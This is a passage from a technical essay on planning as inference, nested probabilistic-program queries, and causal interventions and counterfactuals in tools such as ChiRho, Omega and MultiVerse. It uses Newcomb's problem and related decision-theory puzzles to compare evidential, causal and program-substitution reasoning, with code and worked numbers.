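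If every action has only one possible outcome, the joint and nested weights are equal, because there are no lucky outcomes to favour. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) identifies chance as the key factor in a wider comparison of inference methods. MAP inference looks for the single most probable run, while marginal MAP looks for the best sequence of actions after averaging over everything else. Both do as well as proper planning in a deterministic world. When outcomes are random, marginal MAP commits to a sequence that can't react to events along the way, and MAP also fails to average over what might happen.

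*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and infers a whole policy instead of a single run. It deals with Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A policy's weight depends on its *expected* return, so the averaging comes before the weighting, as in the softmax agent. Scaling up the rewards makes behaviour nearly deterministic, as raising α does for Tom. The paper interprets this scale as certainty about the agent's preferences. A standard MDP has no hidden cause that affects both the agent's choice and the outcome, so EDT and CDT would agree about which policy is best.

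### Newcomb's problem, coded two ways

Nothing hidden influences Tom's choice of restaurant either, so his program can be written without choosing between evidential and causal decision theory. Other programs would require that choice, which evidently occurred to someone writing the textbook. A copy of the chapter in StampyAI's alignment dataset preserves a source comment, next to the passage that introduces planning as inference, that reads "address evidential vs causal decision theory?", but the chapter doesn't return to the question.

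Both theories can be written in the same style. Here is the first version of Newcomb's problem, in which `payoff` returns the usual dollar amounts:

```
var world = function(action) {
  var box = flip(0.5) ? 'full' : 'empty'
  return payoff(box, action)
}

var valueA = function(a) {
  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    return world(a)
  }))
}
```

And here is the second:

```
var valueB = function(a) {
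  return expectation(Infer(function() {
    var box = flip(0.5) ? 'full' : 'empty'
    var action = flip(box === 'full' ? 0.99 : 0.01) ? 'one' : 'two'
    condition(action === a)
    return payoff(box, action)
  }))
}
```

`valueA` passes the action to the world function as a fixed argument that depends on nothing else in the run. It discards no runs, so it again returns the causal values, 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two. `valueB` draws the action after the box, with probabilities that depend on the box's contents. It uses its argument only to select runs with that action, which changes the probability that the box is full. It therefore returns the evidential values, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two.

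Either function can supply the expected utility in `softMaxAgent`. The outer `uniformDraw` only supplies the options to compare, so it doesn't affect which decision theory the agent follows. That depends on whether the inner inference receives the action from outside or generates it along with the hidden state.

`valueA` makes the box independent of the choice both causally and probabilistically. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory to which kind of independence matters. An evidential theorist would say that the box and the choice are not probabilistically independent in Newcomb's problem.

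Passing the action to `world` as an argument doesn't guarantee causal choice. If `world` filled the box according to its argument, `valueA` would return the evidential figures, as happened earlier when the program drew the action before the box. For CDT, the lines that use the argument must describe only what the action brings about, and the language can't check this.

*Implementing Decision Theory* includes code for several theories, but its programmer was unhappy with how it represented the smoking lesion problem. The code needed a representation that EDT could read and then do poorly on, and something like `world` has already lost the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Leike and Everitt's notebook for their sequential theories avoids this by giving every value function the same kind of input, a distribution that defines the environment's probabilities, so the function that reads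 the distribution determines the theory. Similarly, we can recover CDT from `valueB` by changing how the program sets the action, but we can't recover EDT from `valueA`, because it never states how the choice and the box are related.

### Conditioning on the action or on the outcome

Planning as inference seems a natural fit for EDT, since both use conditioning. But EDT conditions on the action and then averages the utilities, while Sally's program conditions on a good outcome and then looks at the action. In a short abstract on their framework, Di Lavore and Román describe EDT as choosing the action that we would observe in the best possible outcome. Read literally, that gives the wrong answer when the predictor is fallible. The best outcome in Newcomb's problem is $1,001,000, and only two-boxers can get it. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the best outcome belongs to a healthy agent who pets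 the kitten, but EDT leaves the kitten alone. (Their formula for the value of an action does average the utilities, so it doesn't have this problem.)

The kitten problem shows how the two coding decisions combine. We can pass the action to the world or draw it with the hidden state and condition on it, and we can average the utilities before weighting (nested) or after (joint). At α = 1, with equal prior weight on the two actions, the probability of petting is:

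| | Nested | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Action passed as an argument | 73% | 73% |
| Action drawn with the hidden state | 0.7% | 40% |

In the top row, petting adds 1 to the utility in every state, so it multiplies each weight by e whichever way we average. In the bottom row, the joint agent still favors not petting, but much less strongly. An agent that pets is probably infected, with a utility of −9, but exp(−9) is so small that the weight for petting comes almost entirely from the healthy runs.

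In Newcomb's problem, joint weighting can even reverse the agent's choice. With utility in thousands of dollars and the action drawn together with the box, as in `valueB`, the joint agent takes one box in 97% of runs at α = 1. At α = 10, it takes both boxes in more than 99% of runs, because the rare run in which a two-boxer finds a full box now outweighs all the others. The nested agent almost always takes one box at either setting. A programmer who saw only the joint agent at α = 10 might mistake it for a causal one.

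### What happens at the edge of a query

An inference inside an inference (programmers call each one a "query") also changes what an observer can learn. Suppose we don't know whether Sally wants a bagel or a cookie, but we see her press button b. Button b is broken and gives either food with equal probability, while button a gives a bagel 90% of the time. *Inference about inference* runs `chooseAction` inside an outer query about her goal and finds that she probably wants a cookie, even though b is just as likely to give her a bagel.

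The inner query divides each button's success rate by the sum of the two rates to get the probability that Sally presses it. If she wants a cookie, the success rates are 0.1 for a and 0.5 for b, so she presses b with probability 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If she wants a bagel, they are 0.9 and 0.5, so she presses b with probability 0.5/1.4 = 0.36. With equal priors, the probability that she wants a cookie given that she pressed b is 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36) = 0.7. Without the divisions by 0.6 and 1.4, both goals would have a weight of 0.5, and observing her choice would not change their probabilities. The divisions account for the fact that a would have been the better button if she wanted a bagel.

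In Monty Hall, rescaling part of the program separately gave a wrong answer because the host actually opened the left door, and that was evidence about the car. Sally's success is only an assumption she makes while planning. Nobody has seen her get a cookie, so the observer should not treat that assumption as evidence about anything outside her planning.

Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, gives the general formula. Let y be something the outer program draws, z something the inner query draws, and D the data that the inner query conditions on. An ordinary program and a nested one then assign these weights:

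single program: p(y) · p(z | y) · p(D | y, z)

nested query: p(y) · p(z | y) · p(D | y, z) / p(D | y)

Because of the extra division, the data change the inner query's distribution over z for each value of y, but they don't make any value of y more or less likely. Zhang and Amin (2022) illustrate this with two coins in *Reasoning about "Reasoning about Reasoning"*. The outer program tosses a fair coin, y. The inner part tosses a coin, x, that comes up true 20% of the time, and requires x = y. This requirement lowers the probability that y is true to 20% in a single program, but leaves it at 50% when the inner part is in its own query.

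`valueB` depends on this protection. While the agent considers two-boxing, the box is almost certainly empty within the inner query. Once the query returns its number, nothing about the box carries over into the evaluation of one-boxing.

### Alice, Bob and two cafés

Stuhlmüller and Goodman's first example of nested queries is a coordination game. Alice and Bob want to meet at one of two cafés but can't contact each other. Alice's own preference gives café A a probability of 0.8, and Bob's gives it 0.45. In WebPPL style, Zhang and Amin's version of the program is:

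```
var alice = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var mine = flip(0.8) ? 'A' : 'B'
    var his  = sample(bob(depth - 1))
    condition(mine === his)
    return mine
  })
}

var bob = function(depth) {
  return Infer(function() {
    var mine = flip(0.45) ? 'A' : 'B'
    if (depth > 0) {
      var hers = sample(alice(depth))
      condition(mine === hers)
    }
    return mine
  })
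}
```

Alice draws a café from her own preferences, simulates Bob's choice and keeps the runs in which they meet. Bob does the same with a simulated Alice. Without `depth` the simulations would nest forever, so at depth 0 Bob chooses from his own preferences alone.

Odds make the result easy to compute. Alice's preferences favour A by 4 to 1, and Bob's by 0.45 to 0.55, or 9 to 11. Requiring two independent draws to agree multiplies their odds, so `alice(1)` gives 4 · 9/11 = 36/11, or about 3.3 to 1. Each further level multiplies the odds by 36/11 again:

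| Depth | Probability that Alice goes to A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.766 |
| 2 | 0.915 |
| 3 | 0.972 |
| 8 | 0.9999 |

At depth 1, Alice is slightly less likely to go to A than she would be from her preference alone, because the Bob she imagines leans towards B. At greater depths, each expects the other to accommodate Alice's stronger preference. If Bob favoured B by more than 4 to 1, the same recursion would lead them both to B.

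Alice's choice is not evidence about Bob's in this program. She conditions on meeting him, but her simulated Bob chooses without any information about her current draw. The `alice` that Bob simulates is a fresh run of the same function. (Predictors that run the agent's own procedure raise the question of what happens when the function itself changes.)

Zhang and Amin prove that the program is equivalent to one in which the recursive calls are not inside queries. The inner query never uses Alice's draw, so its rescaling constant is the same in every run and cancels. Although `alice(8)` is written as a chain of beliefs about beliefs, it is therefore the same as taking eight draws from Alice's preferences and eight from Bob's, then conditioning once on all sixteen agreeing.

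The teaching game in *Inference about inference* doesn't reduce in this way. A teacher has one of two dice and wants to tell a learner which, but may show only one face. Die A has probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for red, green and blue, and die B has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the teacher shows green, a learner who thinks she rolled the die gives B a probability of 60%. A learner who thinks she chose the face to be informative gives B only about 42%, because with die B she could have shown red, which die A never produces. The inner query takes the die as an argument, so its rescaling constant differs between the dice. If we remove the nesting, the probability of B goes back to 60%.

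### The cost of nesting

The examples so far are small enough to calculate exactly. *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models*, for instance, uses enumeration in WebPPL for the softmax agent, which lists every possible run. Larger models need sampling, and sampling inside sampling introduces another problem.

Suppose that the softmax agent estimates each action's expected utility from n random outcomes. With n = 1, the "average" is the utility of a single outcome, so over many outer runs the agent behaves exactly like the joint agent. For the even chance of 10 or 0, at α = 1, the weight is ((e^(10/n) + 1)/2)ⁿ:

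| Inner samples, n | Weight of the gamble (sure 6 has 403) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11,014 |
| 2 | 5,581 |
| 10 | 493 |
| 100 | 168 |
| Unlimited | 148 |

With 12 or fewer inner samples, the agent still prefers the worse gamble, and adding outer runs only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Rainforth shows that this problem is general: apart from a few special cases, the number of samples must grow at every level for the estimate to converge. Existing systems implicitly kept the number of inner samples fixed.

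He distinguishes three uses of an inner query. The first is drawing values from its result, as Alice does, and existing systems handled this incorrectly. The second is using its estimated average as a number, as the softmax agent does. This is a general nested estimation problem that needs checking case by case. The third is weighting a run by the inner query's estimated rescaling constant, which is straightforward, and existing systems did it correctly.

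Even when done properly, nesting slows convergence. With D levels of nesting and T total samples, the mean squared error falls as 1/T^(2/(D+2)) if the inner sample sizes grow in proportion to the square root of the outer one. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as many samples without nesting, 1,000 times as many with one level and 10,000 times as many with two. If every level grows at the same rate, the error falls more slowly, as 1/T^(1/(D+1)). Rainforth also gives an online method that adds inner samples as it goes, without revisiting earlier ones. With the recommended settings, its bias is eventually at most twice that of the fixed scheme and its variance is lower.

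Shan and Kiselyov, in *Theory of mind and bounded rationality without interpretive overhead*, treat approximate inference as a model of bounded rationality. On that reading, an agent that imagines ten outcomes per action and takes the gamble models a person who hasn't thought for long enough. But this agent is always too optimistic about risky options, and the person being modelled may not make that specific error.

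Enumeration avoids the bias, but the computation it needs can grow just as quickly. In the café program, `alice(8)` involves 16 levels of queries, and each level calls the next once for each café. Without caching, that makes 65,535 queries. Since the inner query doesn't depend on the café, caching each result reduces this to 16. Zhang and Amin found a similar effect in programs for two path-planning robots that reason about their own future choices. The programs differed only in whether some code was inside or outside a nested query. The robots followed equally good paths, but WebPPL's default inference took much longer on one program than on the other.

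## Interventions and counterfactuals as changes to a program

`valueA` returned causal values only because its programmer had already separated the action from whatever usually produces it. Few programs are written this way. A simulation of a clinic or a road has a line for every event, and to find the effect of forcing one event, a user has to override its line and leave the others unchanged. Some languages can now make this edit for the user. They differ in which lines a user may override, when the change takes effect, and whether the edited run keeps the random draws of the original.

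### Editing a line by hand

*Patterns of inference*, a chapter of the Church tutorial, makes the edit by hand in a small medical program. In the program, 2% of patients have a cold and 2.1% have lung disease. Each condition causes a cough half the time, and 1% of patients cough for no specific reason. Overall, 3% of patients cough.

To give the patient a cold, say by exposing him to a strong dose of virus, change the line

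```
(define cold (flip 0.02))
```

to

```
(define cold true)
```

and run the program again. The chance of a cough rises to 51%. Forcing a cough with `(define cough true)` leaves the chance of a cold at 2%, because the line for `cold` never uses `cough`. Conditioning on a cough would have raised it to 34%.

The chapter tests for causation by setting A to different values. If this changes the distribution of B, then A affects B. The chapter also defines causal dependence in terms of the code. Expression B depends on expression A if running B ever requires the value of A. It isn't enough for A to come earlier in the program, since a line can run without any later line using its result.

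The new line doesn't have to be a constant. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (2019) has a small library of edits to source code. One applies the do-operator, another shifts a variable's mean, and a third changes its variance. The paper combines the last two to model a student who has to take a test, which may improve her skill and makes her belief about her own ability less noisy.

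### Equal distributions, different interventions

Here are two programs that each produce a pair of numbers. Call this one "x-first":

```
x <- 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
y <- x
```

and this one "y-first":

```
y <- 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
x <- y
```

| | x-first | y-first |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs (x, y) | (0, 0) or (1, 1), 1/2 each | (0, 0) or (1, 1), 1/2 each |
| P(y = 1), given x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
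| P(y = 1), under do(x = 1) | 1 | 1/2 |
| P(x = 1), under do(y = 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The two programs have the same joint distribution, so no amount of data from unedited runs could show which one produced it. But if we replace the line for x with `x <- 1`, y is always 1 in x-first, because y copies x. In y-first, y is still 1 only half the time, because the program draws y before it reaches the edited line.

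Suppose that x is an agent's action and that the agent wants y to be 1. EDT values x = 1 at 1 and x = 0 at 0 whichever program is correct. CDT agrees if the program is x-first, but under y-first it values both actions at 1/2. That is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and no second box. A causal verdict therefore depends on the text of the program as well as on its distribution. (The earlier Newcomb program that drew the action before filling the box was a noisy case of the same thing.)

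Programs with the same distribution can also give the same results under interventions. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026) proves this for logic programs under certain conditions, by reducing an intervention in either program to the same intervention in one shared causal graph. The two copying programs have no shared graph, because the arrow runs from x to y in one and from y to x in the other.

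Experiments can settle the direction of causation when undisturbed data cannot. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) includes a program in which an if statement chooses between "A causes B" and "B causes A", and the data record when someone set B from outside. If x-first and y-first start at even odds in the copying pair, undisturbed runs leave the odds unchanged. Each time someone sets x to 1 and y comes out as 1, the odds double in favour of x-first, so five such results make them 32 to 1. If y comes out as 0 even once when x is set to 1, x-first is ruled out.

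A person's choices can also reveal which program she has in mind. If she wants y to be 1, she would pay to set x to 1 if she believed in x-first, but not if she believed in y-first. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, prove that if someone's preferences over interventions satisfy certain axioms, then there is a causal model, a probability distribution over its outside factors and a utility function that together account for those preferences. They also show when the causal model is unique. On this approach, the causal structure is part of what the agent believes, like her probabilities, and other people can infer it from what she does.

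### A counterfactual in three steps

An intervention is about a fresh run of the program. A counterfactual is about a run that has already happened and how it would have gone if something in it had been different. Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *MultiVerse*, follow Judea Pearl in computing it in three steps:

1. Infer the hidden random draws from what happened ("abduction").
2. Edit the program ("intervention").
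3. Rerun it with the inferred draws ("prediction").

*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel et al., 2021) adapts an example from Pearl that is small enough to work through by hand. With probability 0.7, a court orders riflemen A and B to shoot a prisoner. B fires only if ordered. A fires if ordered, but also fires without an order if he is nervous, which has probability 0.3. The prisoner dies if either man fires. The question is whether the prisoner, given that he died, would still have died if A had not fired.

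| Order given | A nervous | Probability | Prisoner dies | Probability, given death | Dies without A's shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.21 | yes | 0.266 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.49 | yes | 0.620 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.09 | yes | 0.114 | no |
| no | no | 0.21 | no | – | – |

Abduction removes the last row and divides the others by 0.79. The edit replaces A's line with "does not fire". In the rerun, B still shoots whenever there was an order, so the prisoner dies with probability 0.266 + 0.620 = 0.886.

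A plain intervention skips the first step. If someone stops A from firing on a fresh occasion, the prisoner dies with probability 0.7, the probability of an order. If we only observe that A did not fire, the probability of death is zero, because there was no order and so B did not fire either.

The same three questions have different answers in Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor. One-boxing yields $990,000 on average if we observe it and $500,000 if we set it by intervention. If a player took both boxes and found only $1,000, the opaque box must have been empty. If we then change her action to one-boxing and keep the box as it was, she gets nothing.

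CDT, as defined at the start, uses the plain intervention because an agent doesn't know the outcome when it chooses. It may know things from before the action, such as the urge to pet the kitten. The edit can't change these, so conditioning on them before or after the edit gives the same result. The order matters when the action affects the evidence. For example, stopping A from firing and then conditioning on the prisoner's death gives 1, whereas conditioning first gives 0.886.

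### ChiRho, Omega and MultiVerse

Pyro, a probabilistic language built on Python, has a `do` operation that overrides named random draws. Basis' *Design Notes* for ChiRho, a causal library that runs on top of Pyro, call this too limited for most practical causal questions. ChiRho adds a function, `intervene(value, replacement)`, that can go anywhere in a model and accepts any value, random or computed. It changes only the calculations that use its result.

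For a whole program, ChiRho has its own `do`, which takes the program and a list of named draws with their new values, and returns an edited program. The tutorial Basis' *Causal probabilistic programming without tears* introduces it with a relative of the smoking lesion problem. Half the population is stressed. Stressed people smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2. Stress raises the risk of cancer by 0.7, and smoking adds just 0.05:

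| | Observed | Under do |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer among smokers | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Cancer among non-smokers | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Difference | 0.47 | 0.05 |

If an agent loses 10 units of utility when it gets cancer, EDT recommends smoking only if smoking is worth more than 4.7 units, while CDT recommends it if smoking is worth more than 0.5. The tutorial justifies the causal column by assuming autonomy, which means that an intervention changes a few parts of the model and leaves the rest as they were.

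The effect of a line with `intervene` depends on the handler that surrounds the program. One handler discards the replacement value, which gives an ordinary observational run. Another uses only the replacement. A twin-world handler carries both values forward, so a single run yields a factual and a counterfactual result. The Basis documentation also describes a multi-world handler that returns all the observed and intervened values together.

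Omega, the language that Tavares and colleagues designed, applies the edit retroactively. Take their expression

```
let x = 0 in
let y = x + 1 in
y + (y | do(x → -1))
```

The first y is 1. The second is 0, the value y would have had if x had been −1 from the start, so the total is 1. In most languages this wouldn't work, because the program would have stored y as the number 1 before reaching `do`, and changing x would then have no effect on y. Omega is lazy, meaning that it stores the *definition* of y and the definitions y depends on, and `do` replaces x inside that stored copy.

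A user can override any variable in scope this way, even one that holds a function, and the replacement may refer to the old value. For example, if rifleman A had been 20% calmer, his threshold for firing without an order would have been harder to reach, and the prisoner would still have died with probability 0.98. The user can override an unnamed value, such as the x + 2 in 2 · (x + 2), or one hidden inside a function, only after rewriting the program to expose it.

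In Omega, a single object, ω, fixes the result of every random draw, and each random variable is a function of ω. To compute a counterfactual, Omega keeps the values of ω that fit the evidence in the original program and runs the edited program on them. In one example, a player picks 1, the program draws an integer ω from 0 to 6, and she wins if the two numbers are at most 1 apart. She loses, so ω must be 3, 4, 5 or 6. If she had picked 4, three of those four values would have won, so her counterfactual probability of winning is 3/4. On a fresh draw, picking 4 wins with probability 3/7.

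Perov and colleagues built MultiVerse, a prototype engine in Python, around the three steps. It runs the program many times and weights each run by how well it fits the evidence. It then overrides the chosen variable in each run, recomputes everything that depends on it, and averages the results using the original weights. Users can override only random draws that the program defines in advance, not ones that exist only in some runs.

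| | What one can override | When the edit takes effect | Random draws shared with the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChiRho | Any value, with `intervene`; named draws, with `do` | Where the intervention stands | Those that don't depend on the edited value |
| Omega | Any variable in scope, including functions | Retroactively, at the variable's definition | All, through ω |
| MultiVerse | Random draws defined in advance | In each sampled run, after weighting by the evidence | Those that don't depend on the edited value, plus any noise written out separately |

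Without such tools, one can copy the model by hand, edit the copy and connect the two through their background facts. Pearl calls this a twin network. Tavares and colleagues object that each counterfactual then doubles the size of the program. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) describes a similar construction for a language that combines logical rules with probabilities. One copy of the program receives the evidence and the other receives the intervention.

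### Noise hidden inside a draw

The last column of the table can change an answer even when everyone agrees on the edit. Perov and colleagues use a model with two hidden quantities, x and z, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A third quantity, y, is their sum plus noise with standard deviation 2. A programmer can write y as a single draw,

```
y <- normal(x + z, 2)
```

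or give the noise its own line:

```
noise <- normal(0, 2)
y     <- x + z + noise
```

Suppose that y is observed to be 6. The variances of x, z and the noise are 1, 1 and 4, so their expected contributions to y are 1, 1 and 4. If the program draws the noise on its own line, abduction infers the noise and the rerun keeps it, so the expected value of y had z been 0 is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. If the program instead draws y in a single step, MultiVerse has no record of the noise and draws y afresh around x + z, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. A plain intervention gives 0 because it doesn't use the observed value of y, even to infer x.

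The two versions have the same joint distribution over x, z and y and respond identically to every intervention on those variables, but their counterfactuals differ. Perov and colleagues let the user choose between them and warn that it is easy to make this choice by accident. ChiRho also draws new noise by default for anything that depends on an intervention. It can automatically rewrite many draws so that their noise is separate, but Basis cautions that the rewritten mechanism may differ from the real one even if the distributions are identical.

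Two programs can give the same distribution over x and y, even under interventions on x, and still disagree about counterfactuals. Let x and n be independent fair coins, each 0 or 1. In the first program, y equals n. In the second, y equals n when x is 0 and the opposite of n when x is 1. In both programs, x and y look like independent fair coins, and setting x leaves the probability that y is 1 at one half. But if a run gives x = 0 and y = 0, then had x been 1 in that run, y would still have been 0 in the first program and would have been 1 in the second. This difference doesn't affect CDT, which averages over fresh runs, but it matters for regret and blame, which concern the run that actually happened.

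Writing the noise out makes inference take more computation, because y becomes an exact function of the other quantities and a random run almost never produces the observed value. MultiVerse's "observable" draws avoid this by solving for the noise that would produce that value, here y − x − z. Perov and colleagues compared effective sample sizes, which are lower when a few samples have most of the weight. Out of 1,000 samples, the effective number averaged about 15 in Pyro without this method, 823 with a hand-written version of it and 885 in MultiVerse. MultiVerse was also about 14 times as fast per sample as their basic Pyro code, after they adjusted for its use of 16 processor cores.

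### Programs whose causal structure changes as they run

Tavares and colleagues point out that a causal graph is equivalent to a program without branches or loops. The graph's variables and arrows are the same in every run. Ordinary programs aren't limited in this way. In an example from the Church chapter, A requires the value of B only when C is true, so B affects A in some runs and not in others.

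The copying programs can be combined to make a stronger case:

```
c <- heads or tails, with probability 1/2 each
if c = heads:
    x <- 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
    y <- x
if c = tails:
    y <- 0 or 1, with probability 1/2 each
    x <- y
```

If x is set to 1 in whichever branch runs, y is always 1 after heads and is 1 half the time after tails, so y is 1 with probability 3/4. By symmetry, setting y to 1 makes x equal to 1 with probability 3/4. A fixed graph over these three variables would need arrows from x to y and from y to x, which form a cycle, although no single run of the program contains one.

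Recursion also removes the need to know the number of variables in advance. *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses `do` to make recursive calls. To compute 4 factorial, a model with n = 4 uses the result of a copy of itself under do(n = 3), and so on. Each copy draws its random variables again, so this `do` gives interventions, but a counterfactual would also need a way for the copy to share the original's noise.

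Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard developed a theory for models of this kind in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2020). According to Tavares and colleagues, Ibeling and Icard define structural equation models that are computable but can have infinitely many variables. They then give axioms for counterfactual statements and prove them sound and complete, meaning that the statements one can derive are exactly the ones that are valid in these models. Omega is more practical and supplies operations for building and running particular counterfactuals.

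The main demonstration of Omega is a simulated car crash. A driver brakes only if they can see the pedestrian past an obstacle, so the pedestrian's position affects the car's speed in some runs but not others. Given one frame of video, Omega infers the likely positions and speeds, sets the car's initial speed to the speed limit and reruns the simulation. The car would probably still have hit the pedestrian. A counterfactual that moves the obstacle instead takes one more line of code.

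Another demonstration simulates migration between islands by people who plan their own routes. The user conditions on observed migration, then adds a barrier to the map. The edit comes before the planning, so it changes which routes people choose as well as whether their old routes are open.

Changing a program's structure also makes it harder to say what counts as "the same draw" in two worlds. If an edit sends the run down a different branch, the program may reach draws that never happened in the original. In MultiVerse, Perov and colleagues sample these draws from their prior because there is no evidence about them. They note that a stricter causal model would make all the draws before the branch and use them only inside it. Omega identifies each draw by its place in the program, so skipping one draw doesn't shift the results of all the later ones.

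### Interventions without a program to edit

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) represent interventions on causal graphs as diagrams in the freely generated categories that Di Lavore and Román suggested for this purpose. Each variable has a box with one input wire from each direct cause, and a diagram may use each box at most once. Englberger and Dhami prove that these diagrams correspond one-to-one with the interventional distributions. In the kitten problem, the diagram for do(pet) omits the box that produces the action and has "pet" as the input on that box's output wire. A separate map assigns a probability distribution to each box, so x-first and y-first can have different diagrams even though their joint distributions are equal.

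Englberger and Dhami also ask when a simpler graph preserves the interventions of a more detailed one. One permitted simplification is to delete a variable and connect its causes directly to its effects, unless the variable has arrows to two different variables. The hidden state in Newcomb's problem can't be deleted this way because it influences both the action and the payoff. If a modeller deletes it anyway and treats P(e | a) as the mechanism by which the action produces the payoff, even do(one-box) is worth $990,000.

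Tavares and colleagues prove that `do` is more than shorthand for the other operations in Omega, because no local rewriting can replace it. Their proof uses two expressions that compute the same thing, except that one names an intermediate result. The expressions are interchangeable in any program without `do`, but the proof gives a program with `do` that returns 1 for one expression and 0 for the other. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (Román, 2026) nevertheless builds an `intervene` operation out of ordinary sequencing and `observe`. The results are compatible because the user of `intervene` supplies a table of data and a separate causal graph, so the operation doesn't get the causal structure from the program that produced the data.

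His first example has two treatments for an illness with two variants:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with variant 1 | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 78 of 90 (86.7%) |
| Success with variant 2 | 33 of 45 (73.3%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Success overall | 61 of 75 (81.3%) | 88 of 105 (83.8%) |
| Estimate under do | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Treatment A is better for each variant but looks worse overall, because doctors mostly used it for the harder variant. This is Simpson's paradox. Given a graph in which the variant affects both treatment and outcome, `intervene` computes the last row by weighting each variant by its share of all 180 patients (two thirds and one third), regardless of treatment.

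The "do-notation" in the title is functional programming notation for writing steps in sequence, and is unrelated to Pearl's do-operator. It is "magmadic" because the result depends on how the steps are grouped. Román rescales each group separately. This gave a wrong answer in Monty Hall, but it is useful here because each nested block computes one conditional probability.

The method can work even when nobody has measured the common cause. In an invented survey, about 15% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers have cancer. A hidden gene affects both smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs, which the survey records. Smoking raises the chance of tar by 90 percentage points, from 5% to 95%. Tar raises the cancer rate from 10% to 15% among smokers and from 90% to 95% among non-smokers. Half the sample smokes, so on average tar raises the rate from 50% to 55%.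 Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 percentage points. An agent that conditions only on its own smoking would treat it as strong evidence that it doesn't have cancer, while an agent that intervenes would treat smoking as slightly harmful.

If the survey had no column for tar, the graph would have a direct arrow from smoking to cancer alongside the hidden gene. Román's algorithm would then fail, and `intervene` would raise an exception. The algorithm adapts a procedure that Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved complete for ordinary probability distributions, so the failure means that the data and the graph do not determine the effect of smoking.

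## Changing one action or changing the agent's program

Someone has to tell each of these tools which line of a program to edit. That was easy in the clinic program, where a single line gave the patient a cold. An agent's decision can be harder to locate. If a predictor has already run the agent's decision procedure, the program calls that procedure twice, so "Suppose the agent takes one box" could mean changing either the agent's own call or the procedure itself.

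### One procedure, two calls

Here is Newcomb's problem with a predictor of this kind:

```
policy     <- alwaysOne or alwaysTwo, with probability 1/2 each

prediction <- policy() with probability 0.99, otherwise the other action
box        <- "full" if prediction = "one", otherwise "empty"

action     <- policy()
return payoff(box, action)
```

`alwaysOne` returns "one" every time and `alwaysTwo` returns "two". The first line represents the agent's uncertainty about which of them it is running.

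Editing the action means replacing `action <- policy()` with `action <- "one"` or `action <- "two"`. The prediction still comes from the procedure drawn in the first line, so the box is full half the time and the average payoffs are CDT's usual 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. Two-boxing earns 1,000 more whether or not the agent knows which procedure it is running.

Program substitution replaces the definition of `policy` in the first line instead. Both calls use the new definition, so the prediction changes along with the action. `alwaysOne` is worth 990,000 and `alwaysTwo` is worth 11,000.

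In the toxoplasmosis problem, the parasite influences which procedure the agent runs:

```
infected <- true with probability 0.5
policy   <- alwaysPet with probability 0.8 if infected, 0.2 if not;
            otherwise neverPet
action   <- policy()
return utility(infected, action)
```

The line for `infected` never calls `policy()`, so redefining `policy()` does not change `infected`. Substitution therefore gives the same values as editing the action, and the value of petting is higher by 1.

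| | Condition on the action | Edit the action | Replace `policy()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | **990,000** | 500,000 | **990,000** |
| Two boxes | 11,000 | **501,000** | 11,000 |
| Pet | −7 | **−4** | **−4** |
| Do not pet | **−2** | −5 | −5 |

An agent that evaluates its options by substitution takes one box and pets the kitten, the two moves that Everitt and colleagues count as winning.

In the Newcomb program, the two calls agree because each procedure is deterministic. If the agent knew that `policy()` tossed a fair coin at every call, the predictor's toss and the agent's would be independent, and even conditioning on the action would give 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing. Substitution would still favour one-boxing, because a definition under which `policy()` returns one-boxing with probability p has an expected payoff of 11,000 + 979,000p, which is highest at p =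 1.

A causal theorist will object that the predictor ran `policy()` yesterday, and an agent standing in front of the boxes can't change what its procedure was yesterday. Substituting a different program is also an intervention, but on something earlier than the choice. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, points out that a causal agent would agree with the one-boxer if asked before the prediction, because an irrevocable resolution to take one box would then cause the million to be there.

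He contrasts this with a problem similar to the kitten problem, in which a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum. Chewing lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among everyone else. Resolving to avoid gum doesn't affect whether the agent has the gene, however early the agent does it. Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name a difference between the two kinds of problem, and this is a good candidate. It doesn't refute causal decision theory, because a causal theorist can recommend resolving beforehand to take one box and still hold that an agent who never did so should take both.

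### A copy under another name

Substitution changes every call to `policy()`, but only calls to `policy()`. Suppose that the predictor typed out the agent's code long ago and saved it as `model`:

```
policy     <- alwaysOne
model      <- a separate procedure that also returns "one"
prediction <- model() with probability 0.99, otherwise the other action
```

The rest of the program is the same. If we replace `policy` with `alwaysTwo`, the prediction still comes from `model`, so two-boxing is worth 991,000 and one-boxing 990,000. The recommendation changes to two-boxing, even though the unedited program gives the same results as it would if the predictor called `policy()`.

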